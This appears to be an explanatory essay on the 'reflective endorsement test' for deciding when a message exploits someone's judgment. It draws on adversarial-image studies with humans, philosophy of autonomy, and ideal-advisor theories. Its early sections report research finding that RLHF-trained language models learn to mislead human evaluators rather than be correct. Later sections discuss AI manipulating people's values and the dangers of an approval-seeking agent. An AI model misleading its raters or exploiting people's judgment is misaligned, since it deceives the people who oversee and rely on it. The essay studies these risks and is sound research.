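# Reflective endorsement as the test for an exploit of human judgment

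## Adversarial inputs and the missing standard for human error

The reflective endorsement test is a proposed rule for deciding when a message, picture or offer has exploited a person's judgment. Under the rule, an input exploited someone if that person would reject its effect on them after suitable reflection, which might mean more time, more information or a calmer state of mind. The test is mainly for questions of value, such as whether a politician deserves trust or a way of life is worth wanting, where often no independent fact could show a judgment to be wrong. Researchers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) came to the problem from computer vision, where it is usually clear what counts as a mistake.

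An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning system err. The standard case involves an image classifier, a program that assigns a label such as "bear" or "truck" to a photograph. The attacker computes a perturbation, a small pattern of changes to the pixels, by working out how making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would change the classifier's probability for each label. The attacker then nudges all the pixels in the direction that favours the wrong label and repeats the process, keeping every pixel close to its original value. The altered picture of a bear still looks like a bear to people, but the classifier labels it a truck with high confidence. Calling that label a mistake requires a ground truth, a correct label that does not depend on the classifier's output, which people supply for pictures of bears.

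People also supply the standard when developers train language models on human approval. Human evaluators rate or compare a model's answers, and developers turn those judgments into a numerical reward. The training algorithm then makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward is the algorithm's only information about whether an answer is true. If evaluators rate a fluent wrong answer above a clumsy right one, training favours the wrong answer, even if nobody intended it to.

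*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024; RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback) describes an experiment that isolates the effect. The researchers trained a model with an "oracle" reward that tracked correctness directly, then had people judge its answers to a random 160 of their 250 questions. Correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or even fell. Evaluators' tendency to accept wrong answers grew much less than it had under the ordinary, imperfect reward. On the question-answering task, they often chose "unsure" because the oracle reward had not made the model's explanations convincing. The researchers concluded that training with the imperfect reward had led the model to exploit human weaknesses. They could draw that conclusion because they had an answer key. Without one, raters may be unable to tell whether a model has learned to be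 correct or only to persuade them.

### The 2018 experiment on human vision

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) keeps the older definition of an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. It rejects defining one as an input on which the machine departs from human judgment, because humans could then have no adversarial examples at all. The older definition is enough for some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, where the right answer doesn't depend on what a hurried person guesses. Object recognition is less clear, because a picture with altered pixels is no longer a photograph of any natural scene, and it is hard to say what the "real" object in it would be. The researchers assumed that an altered picture kept the label people had given to the clean original,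 on the grounds that the alteration was too small to change what the picture showed.

They then tested 38 people. Each subject sat in a dim room and saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed immediately by a burst of high-contrast random patterns. The subject then pressed one of two buttons: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. The researchers generated the perturbations using ten image classifiers at once, each with an added layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye. A pattern that fools many different networks is more likely to fool another one, and the researchers hoped that the human visual system would be similar enough to these networks to be fooled too.

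The pictures came in four conditions:

- clean photographs;
- photographs with a perturbation toward the other class, of up to 32 steps on the 256-step brightness scale;
- photographs with the same perturbation upside down, which adds as much noise but breaks its fit with the picture;
- photographs of something else entirely, such as an airplane, with a perturbation toward one of the two available answers, so that both buttons were wrong.

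In the last condition, subjects chose the answer that the perturbation favoured more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, which mere noise would not have produced. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. Subjects were also less accurate on perturbed pictures than on clean ones or on those with the inverted pattern. Elsayed and colleagues found that 29 of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs did worse on perturbed pictures than on clean ones, and 22 did worse on them than on the inverted control. The effect was fairly modest. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reported the same experiment with a confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the increase in error rate over the inverted control.

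Elsayed and colleagues then asked whether their perturbations had fooled people or had changed some of the cat images into images of dogs. They answered that the perturbations generally do not change what a person sees when there is no time limit. They invited readers to look at the printed examples, and they surveyed 13 people who had a long time to view one image of a spider that hurried subjects often took for a snake. The unhurried answer was still "spider", so the hurried answer was an error.

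This is a small example of the reflective endorsement test. The researchers had no instrument that measured the true class of an altered picture, so they let the judgment people reach under better conditions overrule their immediate judgment, the verdict a person gives on first meeting an input under ordinary limits. Hardly anyone would object to this in the case of spiders. But the procedure fails when an image fools the unhurried viewer as well. Elsayed and colleagues wrote that anyone who wanted to fool people without a time limit would first need "a better ground truth signal than visual labeling by humans."

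When both buttons were wrong, the bias toward the targeted answer was statistically significant among quick responses but not among slow ones. This is weaker evidence for letting slower judgment decide than it seems, because subjects set their own pace, and the slow answers may have come from pictures on which the perturbation had little effect at any speed.

### What a longer look leaves in place

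Later work questioned both the procedure's assumption about labels and its trust in extra time. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) built their perturbations with networks already trained to resist adversarial attacks. They showed each picture for 200 milliseconds and offered nine animal categories. At the largest perturbation in their main range, people did not name the original category in about 90% of their reports. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, against roughly 11% by chance. These pictures were still much closer to their originals than two ordinary photographs typically are to each other, with a total pixel distance of 30 compared with about 130.

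Gaziv and colleagues put the word "errors" in quotation marks because they scored every answer against the label of the unaltered picture. That caution is warranted, because if nine people in ten see a dog in the altered picture, they may be wrong, or it may have become a picture of a dog. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference and did not settle the question, but 800 milliseconds is still a glance, and looking for a minute might show which is true.

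Veerabadran and colleagues, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, removed the time limit. In their fourth experiment, 389 participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side, one perturbed toward "cat", for example, and the other toward "truck". The pair stayed on the screen until the participant chose which looked more cat-like. The maximum change to any pixel's brightness ranged from 2 to 16 steps, depending on the trial. On average, participants picked the version the networks favoured about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and choices on the same pair shifted toward the "truck" version when the question was about trucks instead. At the smallest perturbation, they picked the favoured version 52% of the time. A neural network not used to make the perturbations picked the same version 85.3% of the time.

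The effect on humans is slight, but it persists even with unlimited viewing time. People are also unaware of it. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) reported in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

The strength of this evidence against extra time as a remedy depends on the question participants were asked. Neither picture was of a cat, so neither answer was a mistake about what the photograph showed. People made relatively few errors, even at 16 steps, when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single perturbed pictures. Unhurried viewers therefore mostly recovered the correct label where there was one, and the bias persisted on a question that the label could not help them answer. In a separate test with no time limit, however, 50 people confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of cases under the strong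 32-step perturbation from 2018, against 8.9% for a control. The researchers acknowledged that the pattern might simply have covered the parts of the animal that people needed to see to identify it.

Participants worked through 104 trials at their own pace, with instructions to use their own perceptual judgment. They had time, but nothing else that reflection usually involves. Someone who learned how the pair had been made might well say that the choice meant nothing to them, or decide to flip a coin. More time alone does not necessarily remove an effect, and these experiments do not show whether more information would.

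Some researchers also doubt the broader claim that people and networks see adversarial images alike. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that the agreement was weak and highly variable. It dropped to near chance once they controlled the choice of pictures and answer options, and they attributed much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses from features such as colour. Much of the work they were answering used images with obvious alterations, so their result does not refute the findings above on tiny perturbations. Their warning about forced choice still applies to those findings, because a 52% preference for one of two nearly identical omelettes, when a person must pick one, falls short of a changed mind.

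### From pictures to values

Seeing an omelette as slightly cat-like does little harm, but the worry behind this research is about judgments that matter more. Veerabadran and colleagues asked whether a perturbation could make a politician's face look more trustworthy, though they had not tested this. In a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, team member Jascha Sohl-Dickstein said he feared AI that uses a person's online history to generate video, audio and text for them live, and that he would not stand a chance against it. If such a system raised someone's trust in a candidate, there would be no unaltered original with a known correct label against which to check their judgment.

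Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum LessWrong, made the general argument in a 2018 post, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. He noted that machine learning systems behave badly on adversarial inputs and in conditions unlike their training, and saw no reason to expect human values to be different. The first problem he described is that an AI sincerely trying to help might cause harm by accident. It might give people power faster than they can mature morally, or invent options that some part of human motivation cannot resist, as social media and video games already do to a lesser degree. Its search for what people most want could in effect be a search for adversarial examples to their values. It might also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

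The second problem was deliberate manipulation, where Wei Dai thought the attacker had an advantage. Someone who wants to change a person's values can check whether the person has adopted the new ones, which gives an AI a clear target to learn from. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and it is unclear how to specify that difference. Blocking all messages would stop the manipulation, but it would also stop the conversations through which people's values improve.

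The argument rests on analogy, and readers challenged it. One replied that people should be able to notice through explicit reasoning when a quick intuition is wrong, and that such reasoning has worked well in environments far from those in which humans evolved. Wei Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but thought that both can err in the same direction and that the check would probably fail under stronger optimization. The commenter cousin_it trusted gut feeling over reflection. He considered reflection dangerous because a grand theory can recommend killing a class of people, and gut feeling is what makes people object.

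Another reader objected to the definition itself. A classifier's error is measured against a label, but it is unclear what a value system's error would be measured against. If a person's values are the standard, they cannot fail to match themselves. Elsayed's team had met the same difficulty with pictures, but they had a photograph to fall back on. Wei Dai answered that human values probably make sense only within a limited range of situations and give nearly random answers outside it, and that random answers should not be called someone's real values. The reader was unconvinced, arguing that any basic value is arbitrary in the sense that no further reason supports it. Wei Dai then suggested that philosophical reasoning might extend the less arbitrary parts of a person's values to strange cases, or find out whether there is an objective morality. That may be right, but it gives no way to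 judge now whether a message someone has just received exploited their judgment.

In the same discussion, one participant suggested a workable standard almost in passing, describing the bad inputs as those on which people behave badly from the perspective of "our endorsed idealizations", meaning improved versions of ourselves whose verdicts we accept. This resembles full-information accounts in philosophy, on which what is good for a person is what they would want if fully informed. It also answers the objection that values cannot fail to match themselves. A person's judgment at one moment and under one set of conditions cannot differ from itself, but their immediate judgment can differ from their reflective judgment, which is the verdict they give, or would give, under better conditions. Suppose a woman watches a video made to suit her fears and comes away distrusting her neighbour. A week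 later she has calmed down, has heard the neighbour's side and knows how the video came to be made. On this standard, the video exploited her judgment if she would then disown the distrust, but if she would stand by it, the video changed her mind without exploiting her judgment.

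## The test stated precisely

In the week after she watched the video, the woman who had come to distrust her neighbour learned two kinds of thing. She heard the neighbour's side, which bears on whether the neighbour deserves the distrust. She also found out how someone had made the video, which bears on whether she is content that it moved her. To say that she would "reject its effect" blurs these two questions. A precise statement of the test has to keep them apart, and it needs six parts:

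- P, the person whose judgment is at issue;
- x, the suspected input;
- b, the baseline input, an ordinary message or option to compare with x;
- J(x) and J(b), the immediate judgments that P gives, or would give, after meeting each of them;
- I, the idealization, a specified set of improvements such as two more days, a list of relevant facts and a calm mood;
- R, the verdict that P reaches under I on the difference between J(x) and J(b).

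The input x exploited P's judgment, relative to b and I, if J(x) differs from J(b) and R is a rejection of that difference. If the two immediate judgments are the same, x had no effect and P has nothing to reject.

The definition includes b and I, so anyone who calls a message an exploit has to say what they are comparing it with and what sort of reflection they mean. An advertisement might be an exploit relative to a plain list of ingredients but not relative to a rival's advertisement. We also can't observe how the woman who saw the video would have judged if she had seen a sober report of the same events instead, so for any one person on any one occasion, either J(x) or J(b) is always a guess.

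### Changing the verdict and rejecting the influence

R can mean two things. In what can be called the verdict version of the test, R is P's second answer to the original question, given after she has met x and gone through I. If the video made her distrustful when a sober report would have left her with no opinion, and a week later she again has no opinion, she has rejected the difference.

In the influence version, someone tells P that x moved them from J(b) to J(x) and explains how. P then answers a new question, whether to accept or reject that influence.

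The versions often agree, but it is easy to construct cases where they don't. Suppose the woman discovers that the neighbour really has been stealing her parcels. She keeps the distrust, so the video was not an exploit under the verdict version. But she may still be angry that someone studied her fears and cut a video to fit them, in which case it was an exploit under the influence version. Now suppose there was no video, and her distrust came from an honest police report that the police later corrected. She drops the distrust, so the report was an exploit under the verdict version. But she thinks she was right to believe the police, so it was not an exploit under the influence version.

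The verdict version is easier to run, because a researcher only has to ask the same question twice, but it treats honest mistakes as exploits and misses any manipulation that happens to lead someone to the right answer. The influence version is closer to what people ordinarily mean by exploiting someone, but its result depends heavily on what the researcher tells the person being tested.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, illustrates this dependence while discussing the popular idea that manipulation is influence hidden from its victim. He points out that anyone who uses that idea must specify what has to be hidden, which could be the outcome the influence aims at, the psychological mechanism it works through, or how it was generated. He imagines a digital health assistant that looks through a user's recent purchases and outputs, "You should be ashamed of yourself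 for ordering that meal." A user might welcome the aim of better eating and not mind that a machine wrote the sentence, yet object strongly to the use of shame. Such a user would endorse the influence after learning only its aim, but might reject it after learning the mechanism. The influence version of the test is therefore of little use unless the explanation covers whatever the person would mind.

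### Frankfurt, Korsgaard and Christman

The influence version assumes that people can approve or disapprove of what moves them. Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), thought this capacity was what makes someone a person. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. When someone wants a particular desire to drive their action, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

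Frankfurt illustrated the idea with three addicts, all with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to win. When the craving wins anyway, he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The "wanton" addict never considers which desire he wants to win. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt was writing about desires and actions, but the structure applies fairly well to judgments too. A woman who still feels distrust and wishes she didn't is much like the unwilling addict.

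The willing addict is a harder case. In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that the man's addiction was the deliberate and calculated work of another person. Frankfurt is concerned there with moral responsibility, and he thinks both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking. The addict still wants the drug after reflection, so there is no exploit under the verdict version of the test. When he learns what the other person did, he might keep the desire but resent how he acquired it, which would make it an exploit under the influence version. If he is grateful instead, there is no exploit under either version, even though his gratitude may be a product of the same calculated work.

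That possibility is a weakness in any test that relies on higher-order attitudes alone. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Gary Watson asked in 1975 what gives higher-order volitions any special relation to oneself, since they are also desires, and a person could have further desires about them. Frankfurt had said that a "decisive" commitment leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this was arbitrary, and in 1988 Frankfurt conceded that the notion was "terribly obscure". Frankfurt's 1971 paper also allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. Whoever applies the test therefore has to rely on the idealized conditions to ensure serious thought.

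In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) used the phrase "reflective endorsement test" in asking what could justify the claims that morality makes on people. She said we look for foundations for ethics because we fear that the true explanation of our moral beliefs "might not be one that sustains them." Those claims pass the test if we still endorse them after learning the true explanation. The influence version applies the same test to a single judgment, which passes if P still endorses it after learning its true explanation.

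One of Korsgaard's examples shows why it isn't enough to check whether an effect is still there. A lawyer's rich client has died and left his money to medical research. She finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew. She could suppress it, but the thought fills her with disapproval. She also believes David Hume's theory of morality, on which people disapprove of unjust acts because such acts generally tend to undermine the system of justice. Because this act would be secret and would undermine nothing, she concludes that her disapproval is poorly grounded in this case, although she may be unable to get rid of it. Korsgaard says that if the lawyer could cure herself of the feeling, she would. Measuring only the strength of the feeling would not reveal that she no longer endorses it.

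Many readers will think that the lawyer's scruple was sound and her reflection was the mistake. The same worry led one of Wei Dai's readers to trust gut feeling over grand theories. Korsgaard responds that the lawyer stopped too soon. Having questioned her disapproval, she can also question whether usefulness is a reason to act. Korsgaard then asks what could end such questioning, and finds her answer in Immanuel Kant's principle that a person should act only on a principle they could will as a law. The reflective endorsement test has no comparable stopping point built in, so the idealization has to supply one. Where it falls matters because a lawyer may reach a different verdict after an hour of reflection than after a year.

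John Christman tried to deal with the grateful addict by looking at how a desire came about. He started from the higher-order theories of Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, as Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, explains, and added a historical component. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman set out in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

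1. they did not resist its development while attending to that process, or would not have resisted had they attended to it;
2. their lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
3. the self-reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

In his reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman wrote that his focus on desires had been too narrow and that he hoped the model could also cover values, character traits and other psychological states. This extension would bring the model close to the judgments at issue here. If the man who created the addict did so by dulling his victim's ability to reflect, the second condition fails, even if the victim is now grateful. This is an advantage over Frankfurt's theory, but the condition is only as clear as the list of factors that inhibit reflection, and both a frightening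 video and a good film surely inhibit some reflection.

Mele noticed another gap. The third condition applies only to the person's reflection, real or imagined, on how the desire developed, so it does not require the person to be rational now. Christman told Mele that he wanted to require present rationality as well. The reflective endorsement test needs the same requirement because it relies on a verdict reached after the judgment it examines.

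Christman's first condition is also weaker than endorsement, because a person can decline to resist a process without approving of it. Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, put a related question to Korsgaard, asking why the reflective self must grant or withhold endorsement at all, instead of passively observing what the unreflective self believes and does. Many people would be indifferent if they learned that an advertisement had made them prefer one brand of soap. Under the definition above, indifference is not rejection, so the advertisement did not exploit them. Despite the name of the test, an input fails it only when the person rejects the effect.

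### Actual reflection, predicted reflection and consent

The "or" in Christman's first condition covers two kinds of evidence. Sometimes a person reflects and reports a verdict, but more often nobody asks them, and the verdict is a prediction of what they would have concluded. Actual reflection leaves a record that others can check, but the person may have reflected badly, and very few people will ever review the thousands of messages that reach them. Predicted reflection can cover every message and any idealization, including ones that nobody could carry out, but it depends on the predictor. For example, an advertiser may be sure that customers would be grateful if they understood, and the customers have no easy way to contradict that prediction.

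A person can agree to an influence before it happens or endorse it afterwards, and neither implies the other. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of someone who asks a recommender system, the software that picks what a user sees next, to influence them to learn more mathematics. That person has consented beforehand but might later regret it. Conversely, someone might be glad that a friend shamed them out of gambling, although they would never have agreed to it in advance.

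Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could seek users' views both before and after their preferences change. A company could ask users how much time they would want to spend on its site next month and have the recommender take the answer into account. Once their preferences had changed, it could ask whether they approved of the change. This approach has the advantage of basing "manipulation" on what users explicitly say they want. But the company profits from the time that users may want to save, and the researchers acknowledge a dispute over whether earlier and later selves can be compared at all. The reflective endorsement test uses the later verdict. Earlier consent can at most be evidence of what that verdict will be, or a fact that P considers in reaching it.

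### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), proposed an approval-directed agent. This agent estimates how highly its human operator would rate each available action "upon reflection", meaning after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Designers often think of an AI agent instead as having a goal and choosing the actions that best achieve it.

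An agent that pursued immediate approval would have a reason to look for exploits. Christiano saw the danger that it might find and take actions that the operator rated highly only because they did not understand them. The reflective rating removes this incentive wherever the operator would eventually recognize the exploit. If the action is sending the operator a message, the rating works much like the influence version of the test. The operator rates the agent's decision to send the message, including how the message affects its reader, rather than just reporting the opinion it produced. The other actions open to the agent serve as baselines.

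Christiano admitted that a formal definition of this value needs formal definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection". He had written algorithmic definitions of approval upon reflection, which he thought could specify the agent's behaviour exactly, but he was hesitant about them. He called defining reflection a tricky philosophical problem, because it is unclear how to work out from a real person what they would do if they made no mistakes. To keep the problem manageable, he preferred modest idealizations, such as what a person would say after a few hours at their desk. That is easier to predict and less likely to be bizarre than what they would say after thinking for a very long time, when they might come to care less about the real world or become convinced that they were living in a simulation. He also argued that rating an action takes much less reflection than rating a whole future,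 since the operator needs to know only what the agent knows.

In one version of the design, the operator reflects on some actions and rates them, and the agent learns from those ratings to predict how the operator would rate other actions on reflection. The predictions will inherit any flaws in these ratings, including those caused by haste or by an earlier message that swayed the operator.

A yes-or-no version of the reflective endorsement test would not distinguish degrees of rejection, since mild annoyance at a catchy jingle and horror at a ruined friendship would count the same. The same problem arises in Christiano's example of an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent also believes that the operator knows whether the bridge will hold. If the operator rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has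 an expected rating of 0.99. The agent therefore drives, because the ratings don't reflect how bad a collapse would be.

### An invented experiment

In an invented example, a city is considering closing a street to cars. Researchers randomly divide 400 residents into four groups of 100. Two groups read an ordinary leaflet about the plan, which is the baseline input. The other two read a leaflet that a computer program has optimized to win approval. Everyone immediately says whether they approve of the plan. A week later, everyone answers again, but one of the two groups that read each leaflet first receives the costs, the forecasts and the main objections, and has an hour to think them over.

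| When residents answer | Ordinary leaflet | Optimized leaflet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| After delay alone | 49% | 60% | 11 points |
| After delay with information and reflection | 48% | 53% | 5 points |

The optimized leaflet raises immediate approval by 20 points. Time removes 9 of those points, information and reflection remove another 6, and 5 remain.

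Adding the 9 and the 6 would not show that residents rejected 15 points of the effect, because an effect can fade without being rejected. A resident who found a sound argument in the leaflet and then forgot it contributes to the 9 points, just like a resident who calmed down and thought better of it. Nobody in the delay-only groups had to think about the leaflet again. If the researchers chose time alone as their idealization, the verdict version would count everything people forget in a week as rejected, which is a good reason not to choose time alone. Persistence doesn't prove endorsement either, as Korsgaard's lawyer shows, and in some real studies the effect of a message has grown with time.

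The 6 points are better evidence of rejection, because those residents had a reason to reconsider. But the design cannot separate the effect of the new facts from that of the hour of thought. Separating them would require another pair of groups with time to think but no new facts. The researchers also asked only about the street plan. Residents who changed their minds on seeing the costs may have no complaint about the leaflet, so the table is evidence about the verdict version but does not test the influence version.

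The researchers need the ordinary leaflet at each step. Without it, they would see approval fall from 70% to 53% and might blame the optimized leaflet for all 17 points, although approval also fell by 2 points among residents who had read the ordinary one. They might also credit the optimized leaflet with all of the 53% who still approve, although 48% of those who read the ordinary leaflet also do. The measured effect also depends on the choice of baseline. If the researchers had instead used a rival campaign's leaflet that won 65% immediate approval, the initial effect would have been 5 points rather than 20.

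Carroll and colleagues describe how hard this choice is outside an experiment. One could compare people with how they were before they used the system, but people also change without being manipulated, often for the better. One could instead compare them with how they would have changed without a recommender, but that might mean random recommendations, posts in order of date, a competitor's product or no platform at all. People might also have become more polarized without the recommender, and it is not obvious that this outcome should be the standard.

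A real study would need groups larger than 100 to support these conclusions. If we compare only the final answers, the standard error on the 6-point figure is about 10 points, so chance alone could easily produce a figure that large. With 2,500 people in each group, it would be about 2 points.

Even perfectly measured averages would not show which residents the leaflet exploited. A 20-point rise could mean that the optimized leaflet won over 20 people in every 100 and put nobody off, or that it won over 50 who would have said no to the ordinary leaflet and put off 30 who would have said yes. The table is consistent with both, and with anything in between. Similarly, the surviving 5 points may include some people who kept a judgment they endorse and others who kept one they would reject if they knew how the leaflet worked. To find out, the researchers would have to explain the optimization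 to each resident and ask whether they still endorse their judgment. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking can bias the answer, because people asked whether a system changed their behaviour may be inclined to say yes.

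## Full information and the ideal advisor

The reflective endorsement test lets a person's informed verdict overrule their first one. Philosophers have long argued about whether informed verdicts should have this authority, mostly in debates about what is good for a person. On full-information accounts, a person's own desires determine what is good for them, but desires that rest on a mistake don't count. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants would not be good for her. People can also fail to want something good for them because they don't know what it is like, as when someone has no desire for pineapple but would love it on tasting it.

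### From Mill's judges to Smith's rational self

John Stuart Mill proposed an early version in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He held that the more valuable of two pleasures is the one preferred by all or almost all people who have experienced both, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. In his view, someone who knows only one is not a competent judge, even about their own life.

Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, considered a version in which each person is their own judge. If "good" has to do with desire, he wrote, it means what someone would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual," of having it. The emotional forecast is especially demanding, since a man can know that a new job means an hour on the train each way and still fail to foresee how the commute will feel in winter.

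Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory (1952) holds that an act is morally right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal stake or favourites, and is consistent and otherwise normal. It gives the same verdict whoever is asking, so it fits the reflective endorsement test badly. The observer might disapprove of a message that left its reader fully informed and grateful.

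Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person testing a desire brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible, at moments when they could affect it. Nobody may use prestige, rewards or value-laden language to push the person. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this treatment or arise from it. Loeb (1995) quotes his shorter description, "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic."

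In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) retells Brandt's case of a Harvard professor who has an offer from Los Angeles and would prefer the new post if the thought of leaving Harvard didn't appal him. That aversion may be the sort of attitude Brandt's therapy would remove, but removing it might not count as reasoning. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper objects that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation. She argues that his procedure separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones but doesn't settle which are rational.

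David Lewis (1989) proposed, roughly, that something is a value if we would want to desire it when we imagined it as fully and accurately as possible. Sobel points out that this doesn't require knowing every true proposition, since most truths don't show what an option would be like to live with. Lewis listed Firth's ideal observer among the views related to his own.

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), added a requirement to reason well. In his view, a person has reason to do what they would want themselves to do, in their actual circumstances, if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates well, which includes making their desires fit together. Smith expected fully rational people to converge on the same desires about any given circumstances. Brandt did not, because his therapy works on whatever desires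 a person's upbringing left them with.

### Why Railton asks for advice

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines giving an ordinary person, A, complete and vivid self-knowledge, full knowledge of the surrounding world, and flawless reasoning about means and ends, and calls the result A+. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make his stomach worse. Lonnie-Plus does know, and knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear fluids and how quickly they would help. Lonnie-Plus would want to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place.

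Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want to want if he found himself in Lonnie's condition and circumstances, ignorance included. He explains in a footnote why he doesn't use the simpler test of what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. A fully informed person presumably has no desire for more information, since he knows there is none left to get. An ordinary person who copied that indifference would stop asking questions when they would help most. For example, the woman who watched the video about her neighbour should probably go and talk to the neighbour, but her fully informed self has no reason to, because she already knows everything the neighbour would say.

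The general problem is called the conditional fallacy. It occurs when a definition bases a property on what would happen under changed conditions, but the change disturbs what the definition was meant to capture. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes the advisor as a device for avoiding it. Railton did not think the device was perfect, because it may be psychologically impossible for A+ to set aside their own present desires when imagining A's position. He compared this to the way a survey, or even a moment's introspection, can alter the preferences it is supposed to measure, and called for caution about any claim that ignores such interference.

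The reflective endorsement test needs the same precaution. Someone who has learned every trick in a film's editing may find the film dull on a second viewing. Their boredom now does not show that they reject the effect the film had on them when they knew nothing about editing.

### A poker invitation under two accounts

Suppose Nadia has given up online poker. The poker site's software works out from her messages that she is lonely on Sunday evenings, and one Sunday it sends her an invitation to a table of friendly regulars. She joins. If the site had sent its usual notice, the baseline input, she would have deleted it.

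To apply Brandt's account, Nadia would spend many Sunday evenings picturing her past losses, the Monday mornings that followed, and the timing of the software's invitation. If her wish to join the table faded, the invitation was an exploit. But some cravings outlast any number of repetitions, and in a passage that Piper quotes, Brandt counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated self-stimulation would actually diminish it. If Nadia's craving is strong enough to survive, both the craving and the invitation pass the test. If a company checked its messages this way, the most addictive ones would do best.

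Railton's advisor gives a different result. The informed Nadia knows that the craving will survive, and she may even feel it herself. But when asked what she would want to want if she were in ordinary Nadia's place that Sunday, she answers that it would be to phone her sister, so on this account the invitation was an exploit. Murphy (1999) compares Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton and notes that only Railton's theory relies on second-order desires. Those desires decide this case because Nadia is in much the same position as Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

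The accounts can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the Sunday message came from a choir and flattered Nadia's voice, which is poor. Listening to recordings of herself week after week might well end her wish to sing in public, in which case the flattery would be an exploit on Brandt's account. The advisor knows how she sounds, but also knows that the choir would give her friends and something to do on Sundays, and so may want her to keep that wish. The message would then not be an exploit under the verdict version of the test, although it could still be one under the influence version if Nadia resented the flattery.

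### Could anyone be the advisor?

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. He rejected the assumption that one mind could know what every life open to a person would be like and then rank them. A written description won't give that knowledge, so the advisor would have to experience the lives, and experiences interfere with each other. In his example, an advisor comparing all of a person's possible first kisses could not, after the first few, experience another as someone who had never kissed anybody.

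The advisor might instead forget each life before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. This keeps memories of earlier lives from affecting how the advisor experiences later ones. But the advisor then remembers judging each life from inside it, with the tastes that life produced, and those judgments may conflict. Some self has to weigh them, and it is unclear why it should be the last one in the series, with its overloaded memory.

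Rosati (1995), who gave the name "Ideal Advisor" to the theories of Rawls, Brandt and Railton, thought that the trouble extended to the advisor's character. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, lays out the steps her argument depends on. Cathy doesn't want a cat because she wrongly thinks she is allergic, so the theory must correct false beliefs. Dave has never thought of getting a cat, although it would cure his loneliness, so the theory must supply missing information. A third person has heard that opera is wonderful but won't want to go until they have sat through some, so the theory must supply experience. Others need training to enjoy something, or would love performing if they were less shy. Each correction looks reasonable, but by the last one the theory requires the advisor to have the right personality.

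Noggle asks which personality the ideal advisor should have. He might prefer a life of meditation if he became more spiritual, or leave philosophy for business school if he became more worldly. Choosing the right traits requires already knowing which life is better, which the theory was supposed to explain. To stay neutral, the advisor would have to judge every option from the standpoint of every person one might become. Mark Johnston, whom Noggle quotes, thought that someone told of such a being's preferences could reasonably answer, "So what?" Sobel raised the possibility that the advisor would find the ordinary person's life so poor that it would recommend death.

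Loeb saw a conflict between two intuitions that make these theories attractive, and doubted that a single theory could satisfy both. One is that a person's good must be able to motivate that person, which favours an advisor who is much like them. The other is that people can be badly wrong about their good, so the advisor has to know far more than they do. Loeb also worried that learning enough might take lifetimes. Limiting the advisor to the science of the day would shorten the task, but then a person's good would depend on what scientists happened to have discovered by then.

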